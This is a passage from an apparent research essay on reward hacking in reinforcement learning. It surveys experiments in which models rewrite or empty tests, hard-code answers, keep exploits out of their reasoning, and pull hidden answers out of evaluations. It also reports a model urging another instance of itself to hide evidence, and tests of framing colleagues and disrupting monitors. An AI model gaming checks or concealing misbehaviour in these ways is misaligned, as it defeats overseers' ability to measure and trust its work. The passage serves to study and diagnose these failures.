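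Not every pass is clearly an exploit. Zhong and colleagues discarded altered SWE-bench tasks that the original fix could pass, but a different legitimate fix might still pass some of the tasks they kept. One of their examples requires an error message to match two different words, and a message containing both would pass without any trick. A model may also misunderstand what the task requires. Claude Opus 4.1 once justified following an altered test by citing backward compatibility, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or an honest mistake.

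Changing the setup without retraining the models had large effects. Hiding the tests reduced passes to nearly zero, but a model can hardly meet an absurd demand it cannot see, so the effects of changing the instructions are more informative. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 92% under one of the looser prompts and 1% under the strictest one, while o3 went from over 85% to 33%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving models a way to abandon the task and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The tests were the same, so GPT-5 and o3 could often recognize that something was wrong with them.

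ImpossibleBench tests finished models, so it can't show whether training on a checker caused the behaviour. Showing that requires evidence from training runs.

### How training finds an exploit

A policy can learn to exploit a checker without reasoning about it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who planted false positives in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the policy ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this kind of harm, because the policy did not learn to exploit it. The damage depended on how often the base policy already produced the trigger and how much advantage the trigger gave.

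#### Demonstrations in the training data

Khalifa and colleagues studied the same process in an environment where the model could edit the tests. Their task comes from the game Countdown, where players combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. The model receives one file with the numbers and the target and another with the test, and it may rewrite both. It earns a reward for passing the test and a small one for formatting. A held-out check compares the answer with the original numbers and target. A wrong answer can pass the test only if the model has changed the problem or the test, so every false positive here is an exploit.

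With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to hack. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, hacked in about 60% of its outputs. The other six models got better at the actual task.

Khalifa and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on those six models after fine-tuning each one on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and about 190 of them (1.2%) contained exploits that o4-mini had produced unprompted. Two of the six models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reached hacking rates of 80 to 90% during reinforcement learning. These were the only two of the fourteen runs to reach that level. Two other models stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

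The demonstrations appear to have caused the difference. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the exploits from the fine-tuning data and repeated the run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems without exploits. A model's resistance to hacking also depended on how many exploits it was trained on. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models whose hacking rate had stayed below 20%, reached about 80% after fine-tuning on a smaller dataset in which 5% of the solutions were exploits.

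Hacking also spread to other tasks and took different forms there. On HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models a few tests and hid the rest. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that exploited them rose from 3% before this training to 38% after. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it rose from 4% to 41%. In Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had almost always disabled the test, but on HumanEval the models tended to hard-code the visible answers. Behaviour that adapts to the task is better evidence of a general tendency than one exploit repeated many times. However, a language model labelled the exploits, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial.

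#### An exploit that fails, retreats and returns

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied this process more closely. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. The models couldn't see the tests, but they had permission to replace the function that ran them, though no prompt suggested doing so. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests.

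Training went through three phases. For about the first 10 steps, the models often replaced the test function, but their own programs failed the new tests. For about the next 15 steps, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25, they went back to replacing the tests, now with versions that checked nothing. Both models followed this pattern with all five random seeds. After training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of test problems when it had access to the test function. When it had no access, it solved only 1.2%, compared with 15.2% for the same model trained without access.

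Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, but it might equally be an innocent habit. Programmers often write tests alongside their code, and a test that the model's own program fails is a poor attempt at cheating. The replacement tests are clearly aimed at the checker only once they stop checking anything.

Ordinary GRPO updates could produce this change. Wu and Tang sampled 16 programs per problem. Suppose all 16 compile but only one earns the full reward, by replacing the tests with an empty version. That program's advantage is √15, or about +3.87, and each of the others gets about −0.26. The next updates make empty tests more common, whether or not the model has reasoned about them.

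If eight other programs in the group solve the problem honestly, the exploit's advantage falls to √(7/9), or about +0.88, the same as each honest solution's. This agrees with Wu and Tang's results from varying the supply of honest rewards. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, did. Hacking returned sooner when they limited how many correct programs could contribute to each update, and sooner still when the limit was lower.

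In ImpossibleBench, models exploited the tests more often on tasks whose original versions were easier, which seems to point the other way. But no honest solution to the altered tasks passes, so reward is no easier to earn honestly on an easier task. The model may instead have more time to find an exploit, as Zhong and colleagues suggest.

### What the reasoning reveals

Two outputs from Countdown-Code show both the value and the limits of reading a model's reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the demonstrations, failed to reach 57 and wrote that it could override the test to accept any answer. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had not seen them, also failed to reach 57. It wrote that the problem might contain an error, settled for an expression equal to 175, and changed the target to 175. The change served only to pass the test, but the model's explanation reads more like a misguided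 attempt to be helpful. In both cases the prompt stated that only a passing test would earn a reward, so the models were partly following instructions when they reasoned about the test.

Reasoning can also leave out an exploit completely. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained open models on hard programming problems in an environment with three known loopholes. In some runs with a KL penalty, the model worked through an algorithm in its reasoning, then used a loophole in its answer. In matched runs without the penalty, the reasoning mentioned the loophole much more often, possibly because reasoning takes many tokens and the exploit only a few, so a policy can keep the penalty low by changing only its answer. Golechha and colleagues compared too few runs to be sure that the penalty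 was responsible.

A reader of their post then deleted the reasoning of one of the released models before it answered. All 20 answers still used an exploit. The check was informal, but it suggests that the reasoning wasn't needed to produce the exploit. A developer who relied on the reasoning alone would have misjudged such a model.

Wu and Tang examined their models' internal activations. They wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations that differed in whether the speaker took a shortcut, and used the average difference in activations as a "shortcut" direction. They built similar directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated. The shortcut direction separated exploits from other outputs far better than control directions such as formality. The deception and evaluation directions tracked hacking only weakly. Wu and Tang conclude that the models represent hacking mainly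 as opportunistic shortcut-taking rather than deliberate strategy.

The experiment does not fully support this conclusion. Some of the shortcut sentences describe gaming a metric, such as closing support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closed tickets. A direction built from such sentences could reflect awareness of the checker. The weak deception signal is still some evidence against a hidden agenda, at least in these small models.

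### Misbehaviour beyond the checker

A model that learns to exploit a checker might also learn to behave badly elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues repeated an Anthropic experiment on this question, using four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. In one setting, the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them. In another, the models learned about the loopholes from about 70,000 synthetic documents and got no hints in the prompt. All four models learned to hack in the first setting, but only the two Olmo models did in the second.

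The wider effects were inconsistent. Golechha and colleagues tested, among other things, whether a model would frame a colleague or disrupt a system that monitored it. In the second setting, misalignment across the tests averaged between 5.7% and 12.8% in the runs that learned to hack. Most of the increase came from the test about framing a colleague, where one run reached 65%. That run also had the highest average, 12.8%, but its increase was not clearly significant because an identical run with the loopholes closed had also drifted towards misalignment. When they combined the two settings, misalignment in the largest model decreased. This is evidence that hacking can spread into other misbehaviour in some models, but not that it usually does.

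The way a prompt describes an exploit might influence what the model learns from it. A model rewarded for breaking a rule may learn to act as a rule-breaker. Inoculation prompting tries to avoid this by permitting or requesting the exploit during training, so that using it breaks no rule, and removing that instruction afterwards. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt with Olmo-7B. The model learned to hack under all of them, and fastest when the prompt asked it to. Permission didn't clearly reduce wider misbehaviour, and the highest rates of misbehaviour on the two tests about colleagues and monitoring came from runs with inoculation prompts.

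Khalifa and colleagues had more success with a narrower aim. They trained two models with a prompt that described the loophole, and both hacked almost every time. When they removed this description from the prompt, hacking nearly disappeared. However, they measured only hacking on the same kind of task, not wider misbehaviour.

### When a model exploits the evaluation too

A held-out check can usually reveal regressional, extremal and causal effects, because the false positives depend on the training checker's weaknesses. But a policy that exploits whatever checker is applied to it may also exploit the held-out check.

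METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, encountered this problem while estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On METR's standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had evaluated. In one task, the model used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

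The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, cheats in eight attempts, and makes two honest attempts, one of which succeeds. Its success rate is 10% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, and 90% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success treats finding a loophole as the skill the task was meant to measure. Discarding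 the cheating attempts assumes that the honest ones are representative. In METR's data, discarding them also left several of the informative long tasks with no attempts, which helps explain why the middle interval is so wide.

METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond the state of the art. It also warns that cheating rates depend on the wording of tasks and prompts, as Zhong and colleagues found in ImpossibleBench.

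GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. In incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model tried to get another instance of itself to hide evidence. METR was still somewhat reassured that the behaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and disclosed it. OpenAI had also avoided training against the model's reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions in that reasoning. METR would be more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection.

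## Telling which effect let a wrong solution pass

The code of a wrong program often doesn't reveal which Goodhart effect let it pass. Take the odd-only median program:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

It passes all three tests but gets many even-length lists wrong. Any of the four effects could have produced exactly this code.

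- Regressional: the base policy often forgot about even-length lists, and the tests didn't catch the mistake.
- Extremal: the base policy nearly always called a library function that handles both cases, so a pass was reliable. A bonus for speed then moved the policy to hand-written code, for which three odd-length tests are a poor guide.
- Causal: the checker included a linter that warns about functions with more than one return statement. The policy used to write one return for odd lengths and another for even lengths, and it got rid of the warning by deleting a branch.
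- Adversarial: the prompt showed the tests, and the model left out the code for even lengths because no test needed it.

A wrong solution looks like an ordinary mistake even when the model wrote it specifically to pass the tests, so telling the two cases apart takes experiments.

### Five checks

1. Run the checker again on the same program. If the verdict changes, redrawn noise helped the program pass. If it doesn't, frequent noise is ruled out, but rare noise is not. A wrong program that passes half the time survives ten reruns about once in a thousand tries, while one that passes 95% of the time survives them 60% of the time.
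2. Sample the base policy on the same task and keep only the outputs that pass. If the error is as common there as among the trained policy's passes, training didn't create it.
3. Test both sets of passing programs outside the checker's usual range, for example on even-length lists and very long ones. If the base policy's programs hold up and the trained policy's fail, this points to an extremal effect. If both fail equally often, the gap was already letting mistakes through before training.
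4. Change surface features and keep the behaviour. In the linter example, the developer can add a second return statement that gives the same value. If the reward falls, it depended on something that has no bearing on correctness.
5. Hide or change the checker without retraining, and sample again. If the error disappears when the prompt no longer shows the tests, the model was responding to them.

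For the odd-only program, three of these checks are enough to separate the four causes.

| Cause | As common among the base policy's passes? | Extra return statement lowers the reward? | Disappears when the tests are hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistake | Yes | No | No |
| Speed bonus | No | No | No |
| Linter warning | No | Yes | No |
| Visible tests | Perhaps | No | Yes |

The "perhaps" is needed because a base policy may already tailor its code to visible tests, so an error can predate training and still be adversarial.

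Rerunning a checker in an identical environment may just repeat the same fault. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) lists network availability, computing resources and dependency resolution among the influences on test results. The verdict may also have nothing to do with the program. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, reports that the grader applied the reference solution in 2.5% of cases. A developer can catch this by submitting an empty program to see whether it passes. Asking other graders adds less evidence than their number suggests, because their errors are correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

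Samples from the base policy should be filtered to remove the outputs that fail. In Zhang's control, every error pattern was rarer in the unfiltered base samples than in the trained models' rewarded outputs, which could have been mistaken for learning. The most useful quantity is the ratio of this wrong program to correct programs among the passes. Idealized training leaves that ratio unchanged, but it rose 1,300-fold in the speed-bonus example with the sampling program. A small sample can't establish that an error is new, since finding none in 300 base outputs is still compatible with a rate of about 1%. Outsiders usually can't run this check on commercial models because they have no access to the base policy.

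*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different control. It measures how much of the policy's newly gained credit on rubric criteria is rejected by a panel of stronger graders. This excludes errors that the original grader was already rewarding. But the policy can newly gain credit on a criterion because training made an existing behavior more frequent, so the measure doesn't fully replace sampling the base policy.

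The third check depends on what counts as the usual range. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Length gives a natural scale for lists of numbers, but programs have no obvious scale, so a developer has to decide how rare a kind of program must have been before training for it to count as outside the range.

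Hiding the tests can also mislead, because honest programmers learn about the task from its tests. If the model handles even-length lists only after seeing one in a test, the developer should keep the tests hidden and mention even lengths in the instructions. A model that only needed a reminder will then handle them too.

### Score inflation without training

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied graders that see a question and an answer but no reference answer. In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 LiveCodeBench problems and then graded them itself. Zhou selected programs that the grader accepted and checked them against hidden unit tests.

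With one program per problem, the acceptance rate was 20 percentage points above the unit-test pass rate. With 16 to choose from, the gap was 59 points (95% interval 51 to 67). Selection raised the unit-test pass rate only from 27% to 29%. The model's weights never changed, so it can't have learned to exploit the grader.

A fixed false-positive rate is enough to explain a rising score with flat correctness, so that pattern alone doesn't show learned exploitation. The grader accepted about 47% of single programs, and with 16 attempts per problem it accepted at least one program on about 88% of problems. This is the same ceiling on resampling described earlier.

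The best-of-n result, which Zhang cites as support for selection, doesn't show that training only selects, because Zhou's main training runs used a different model, task and method. In those runs, Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K in a format that suppressed its reasoning and kept its accuracy low. It learned through direct preference optimization from pairs of answers, one that the model itself had accepted and one that it had rejected. On the full test set, acceptance rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%.

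If training had made all accepted answers more common in the same proportion, accuracy should have risen to about 27%. This estimate pools all the questions, and the expected gain would be smaller if most rejected answers came from questions the model never gets right. Zhou also had graders from three model families mark the answers. After training, all three newly accepted 255 wrong answers, and for 117 of these, none had accepted the earlier answer. This suggests that the errors were new, but the base policy might have written the later answers on another attempt.

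The test questions were also new to the model. Best-of-n needs a grader to choose among answers to each question, but the trained model gave acceptable answers to new questions more often without a grader. It must have learned a general tendency, even if the base policy already wrote such answers sometimes.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, show why new questions are a useful test. They trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a hash of the question and answer so that there was no pattern to learn. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the models' wrong answers to the training questions but only 35–36% on new questions, which is chance, so the models had memorized wrong answers to individual questions. By contrast, models trained with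 a grader that rewarded long answers also gave longer answers to new questions, in all eight runs.

The inflation Zhou found on new questions looks more like the result of one form of answer spreading across questions. Zhou argues against surface gaming because the wrong answers accepted after training were shorter on average and cleanly structured, with errors in the arithmetic. But the grader could be accepting those answers because they are short and clean. Rewriting them in the base policy's style, with the same arithmetic, would test this.

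The grader was able to catch the errors. In a 128-question audit, Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when prompted to recompute the answer before scoring, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison. Under best-of-16 selection on code, the same requirement reduced the gap from 38 points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter grader, but slightly increased it for a 1.7-billion-parameter grader, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

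### Four hard cases

#### A flaky test that an agent reruns until it passes

Suppose a faulty test accepts a wrong program on one run in seven. An agent that can run the test up to ten times gets a pass 79% of the time. If correct programs always pass, Youden's index J falls from 0.86 to 0.21. The noise no longer averages out, as it did when each program had one run, because the agent keeps the pass and discards the failures.

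The first check identifies the noise but not why the builds were rerun. Developers often have good reason to rerun failed builds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 1,960 Java projects in which developers reran 3.2% of builds, and about 68% of those were flaky. The 68% figure applies only to builds that someone chose to rerun.

The developer can make the test deterministic. An agent that was rerunning the test in case it was flaky should soon stop and fix its code. One that reruns it as often as before may have learned the habit from the reward, but the experiment can't show whether it understands why rerunning raised its reward. The noise is regressional in either case, and the developer may not find out whether the reruns are aimed at the checker.

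#### An agent that writes its own weak tests

An agent forgets about even-length lists, writes a program that handles only odd-length ones, and tests it on three odd-length lists. The same oversight explains both the code and the tests, so the weak tests aren't evidence of an exploit.

The developer can measure the tests' strength by running them on wrong programs that the agent didn't write. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) measures verifiers in a similar way, on a fixed set of candidate code repairs. A verifier trained with reinforcement learning rejected 87.4% of the incorrect repairs, compared with 73.0% for one trained only on examples. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) applies a simpler requirement to automatically built test suites, which must fail on the buggy code and pass on the repaired code.

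Neither measurement shows why the tests are weak. To find out, the developer can ask the agent to test someone else's median function. If the agent now includes an even-length list, it knew about the case and left it out of the tests for its own program, which points to an adversarial effect. If it leaves the case out again, it more likely didn't think of it.

#### An ambiguous instruction

For an even-length list, the odd-only program returns the larger of the two middle values. Statisticians call this the high median, and Python's standard library has a function for it. If the instruction was only to "return the middle value", the program follows it reasonably.

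All five checks assume that someone has already decided what counts as wrong. Agreement between runs isn't enough to decide this, because Zhang points out that five runs that share one wrong convention look the same as a broken test suite. Even tests that fail on buggy code and pass on repaired code may still not match the instruction.

The developer can state the intended convention and sample again. If the model switches to the mean of the two middle values, the problem was in the instruction. Otherwise, the five checks apply. Under the original instruction, there may be no right answer about whether the program was a false positive.

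#### A hard-coded answer without visible reasoning

The stored-answer program is plainly aimed at the checker, even if the developer can't see any reasoning. New tests can rule out memorization but can't distinguish a habit of copying from a deliberate choice.

Internal activations are only a partial substitute for reasoning. Suppose a probe for cheating reads 0.9 on exploits and 0.1 on honest programs. If training raises the share of exploits from 5% to 60%, the average reading rises from 0.14 to 0.58, even though the model represents each kind of program as before. Zhang points out that, for probes in general, selecting an existing tendency raises the readings just as learning a new one would. Running the probe on the same fixed programs before and after training avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether the model chose the exploit deliberately.

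### Objections to the four categories

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's post, argues that the regressional effect isn't what Goodhart's law was about. If higher values of an imperfect proxy still mean better results on average, choosing the highest value remains sensible, and the proxy is as good a measure as before. The response suggests reserving the name for failures beyond this unavoidable error.

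It is fair to object to the name "regressional Goodhart", since repeated sampling from a fixed policy leaves P(correct given pass) unchanged. But the category is still necessary for diagnosis. On the median task, idealized training raised correctness only half as much as the pass rate, even with no other effect present. A developer without this baseline might wrongly attribute the gap to exploitation.

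The post also objects that "adversarial" is too broad and is defined in terms of agents, while the other categories are defined mostly in statistical terms. This makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap. They do overlap, since Manheim and Garrabrant say that adversarial effects work through the other three. Manheim replied that every failure involving several agents is a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

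One approach is to give each wrong pass two labels, one for how the proxy diverged from the goal and one for whether the program was written to exploit the checker. The stored-answer program is causal, because it produces passing test results without computing a median, and it was written to exploit the checker. The odd-only program passes because of the same gap in the tests whether or not it was written to exploit the checker.

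The second label has practical value. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* describes regressional and extremal effects as "over-optimization mistakes" that people should be able to avoid. A policy that targets the checker is harder to deal with, because it may find another exploit after a repair.

The effects also often occur together, which is a problem for the five checks. A grader might accept an empty solution that has a confident opening and a tidy layout, when either feature would have been enough. Removing only one leaves the verdict unchanged, so a developer who tests them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The developer has to remove them together as well as separately. For the same reason, the shares of wrong passes that disappear with each repair needn't add up to 100%.

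### Other ways to divide the errors

A simpler scheme separates random errors from systematic ones. It needs little more than reruns and predicts fairly well whether an error will average out in training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) shows the harm systematic errors can do. Each class of checker bug let through a recognizable family of wrong answers, and even a minimal training loop then produced high reward with low correctness. But the scheme can class the errors that let the odd-only, sampling, polished and stored-answer programs pass as systematic, even though they need different repairs.

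Another scheme, in *The Verification Horizon*, divides false positives into natural gaps, which arise passively from weak tests, and engineered exploits, in which an agent actively uses leaked information such as a reference solution from the internet. A developer can use this distinction to decide whether to improve the tests or restrict the agent's access. However, a copied reference solution is normally correct, so it is a false positive only if the goal also requires the agent to solve the task itself. Such cases can be common. Before adding defences, *LEGO-RL* recorded agents reading the repository's git history at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%. The scheme also has no clear place for an odd-only program written with the tests in mind, which uses a natural gap on purpose.

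A third approach classifies the outcome, regardless of the mechanism. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which over-optimizing the proxy is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form. They model optimization as keeping only solutions whose proxy value exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold.

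| Outcome | Correlation between proxy and goal among the solutions kept | Expected goal value |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below a limit short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

Normally distributed quality and error give the benign outcome when quality varies more than the error does. At high thresholds, each extra point of proxy value then adds about

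(Var(G) + C) / (Var(G) + Var(Z) + 2C)

points of expected quality, where G is quality, Z is the error and C is their covariance. With a quality variance of 4 and an error variance of 1, this is 0.8 if the two are independent. It falls to 0.71 if C is 1, so that better answers tend to get more generous errors, and rises to 1 if C is −1.

The strong outcome occurs in their example with heavy-tailed errors, where the largest errors tend to fall on the worst solutions. In that example, a larger shape parameter means a lighter tail, and the expected goal value falls faster as the threshold rises. Doubling a high threshold cuts that value to a quarter when the parameter is 3 and to a sixteenth when it is 5. The relation between error and quality can therefore matter as much as the size of the errors.

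A pass/fail checker doesn't fit these definitions well, because its threshold can't keep rising. The expected goal value among passes is P(correct given pass), and any false positives keep it below 1, so every checker with false positives counts as weak. Following correctness during training is more informative. In Zhou's main runs, correctness stayed flat, which resembles the weak form. The smallest model that Yao and colleagues trained only for clean code lost most of its correctness, which is closer to the strong form. A developer can use such a result to decide whether to stop the run, but not what to repair, because correctness can be as flat under a grader with random verdicts as under one the policy has learned to exploit.

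## Which effect dominates as optimization gets stronger

*Embedded Agency* suggests, as a rough generalization, that the effects "start appearing at successively higher levels of optimization power", in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A natural but stronger hypothesis is that regressional effects dominate when optimization pressure is weak, causal and extremal effects when it is moderate, and adversarial effects when it is strong. This hypothesis is stronger because it concerns which effect does the most damage, rather than when each first appears.

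The hypothesis needs four premises:

1. Regressional effects require no change in the policy, so they come first, and they matter less as optimization gets stronger.
2. Causal and extremal effects require the policy to move away from the base policy, which takes a moderate amount of training.
3. Adversarial effects require a strategy aimed at the checker, which only strong optimization finds.
4. Optimization strength alone sets the order, so different policies and checkers go through the same stages.

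### What a rising false-positive rate does to a pass

Changes in the false-positive rate b during training roughly separate regressional effects from the other three. If a checker's errors are random, training can't change b, because no property of a wrong solution makes it more likely to pass. In extremal, causal and adversarial effects, the policy's wrong solutions shift towards kinds that the checker accepts, so b rises even though the checker stays the same.

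In the earlier example, where b is 0.15 and half of the policy's solutions are correct, 57.5% of solutions pass, and 87% of those are correct. If b rises to 0.6 and half of the solutions are still correct, 80% pass, and 62.5% of those are correct. The developer sees a higher pass rate, but each pass is weaker evidence that the solution is correct. For 90% of passing solutions to be correct, 57% of all the policy's solutions must be correct when b is 0.15, and 84% when b is 0.6.

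A fixed gap complicates this rule, because b also rises when training only removes programs that fail. In that case, the ratio of wrong passes to correct ones stays constant, as it roughly did in Zhang's runs with leaky tests. A developer who measures b during training should therefore also measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, and suspect another effect if both rise.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic checker

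Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted known errors in an accurate checker and tracked b throughout training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, and each step used four answers to each of 64 new problems. Both models started with roughly 20% of answers right.

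The table shows accuracy on 500 fresh problems after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
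| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Each row is a separate run, so comparing 85.6% with 0.6% compares two checkers. Neither model fell that far within one run, although the "python" runs did end far below where they began.

Egashira and colleagues report that random errors delay training, but that accuracy eventually gets close to what an accurate checker would give. That description fits Qwen better than OLMo, which finished 13.5 points lower when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. They report that rejecting a particular format also only delays training, because the policy learns to avoid the format and then gets accurate rewards.

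With systematic false positives, training plateaus or collapses. When the checker accepted near misses, b rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, so the policy had almost nothing left to learn from, and accuracy stalled. Accuracy didn't fall, because a policy that gets close to the right value can still get it exactly right.

When the trigger word was "Certainly", the models mostly kept their normal reasoning and put the word in front of it. With "python", they wrote something that looked like Python code, followed by an output block with an arbitrary number in it, even though no program had run. Rewarding the word "python" had reinforced a whole way of answering that gives wrong results.

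#### How common the trigger is, and how good the answers around it are

Egashira and colleagues explain the outcomes with two quantities. The first is how often the base policy already produces the trigger. The second, which they call the trigger's conditional advantage, is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect checker. It measures whether those answers tend to be better or worse than the policy's other answers. Conditional advantage is different from the reward that the trigger brings, which is 1 for every trigger with the planted checker.

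For example, suppose 20% of all answers are correct. A perfect checker would give correct answers an advantage of +2 and wrong answers −0.5. If answers with a certain phrase are correct 30% of the time, the phrase has a conditional advantage of 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5, or +0.25. If they are correct 14% of the time, the conditional advantage is −0.15.

To test the explanation, Egashira and colleagues drew 10,240 answers from the OLMo base model and listed three-token phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained about 60 models, each with a different phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show the pattern:

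| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that accompany good answers become more common along with those answers, and accuracy plateaus. A phrase that accompanies bad answers can disappear if it starts out rare, because the policy finds enough reward elsewhere, but if the phrase starts out common, the policy may settle on it. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the instructions from its prompt and never gave an answer.

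The checker's error rate before training does not predict how training turns out. The checker that rewarded "reason step by" at first accepted about 13% of wrong answers, and training with it ruined the model. The checker that accepted a random 50% of wrong answers lowered the same model's score by 6 points. In another comparison, Egashira and colleagues used checkers that accepted near misses only above the right value or only below it. Both had a lower initial error rate b than a checker that accepted near misses on either side, but they gave worse results, probably because a one-sided error trains the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

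How reliably the trigger is rewarded also matters. When "python" earned a reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the word at all. A plausible reason is that once the policy can get more than 80% of the sums right, correct answers earn more reward than a trigger that works 80% of the time.

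Even extreme false negatives did not stop the models from finding answers the checker accepted. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misclassify them.

These results held across three random seeds and in shorter runs with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The starting model made a larger difference. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that error did it no harm, but accepting near misses made it collapse at all but the strictest tolerance. The experiments cover a single task with simple artificial errors, whereas real checkers have several errors at once. The experiments are good evidence that a checker with a low initial error rate can ruin a model, but they provide little evidence about how often this happens in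 practice.

### When the wrong share of passes grows

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the condition under which wrong passes gain on correct ones. They assume a fixed checker that accepts every correct solution, and a policy that follows the exact gradient of the pass rate in tiny steps. Let G be the correct solutions, H the wrong ones that pass, and N the ones that fail, and let q be the wrong share of passes. For each group, s is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Then q grows exactly when

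(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The first term, leakage, is positive if the changes that favor correct solutions over failing ones also favor wrong passes over correct ones. On the median task, a policy might improve by learning to sort the list and return the middle element. If this helps the odd-only program more than the correct one, learning the task also raises the wrong share of passes. Leakage can also be negative, which pushes the wrong share down.

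The second term is a bias towards wrong passes. It is never negative, and it grows with q because wrong passes contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share. If nothing else changes, a larger share of wrong passes is therefore more likely to keep growing.

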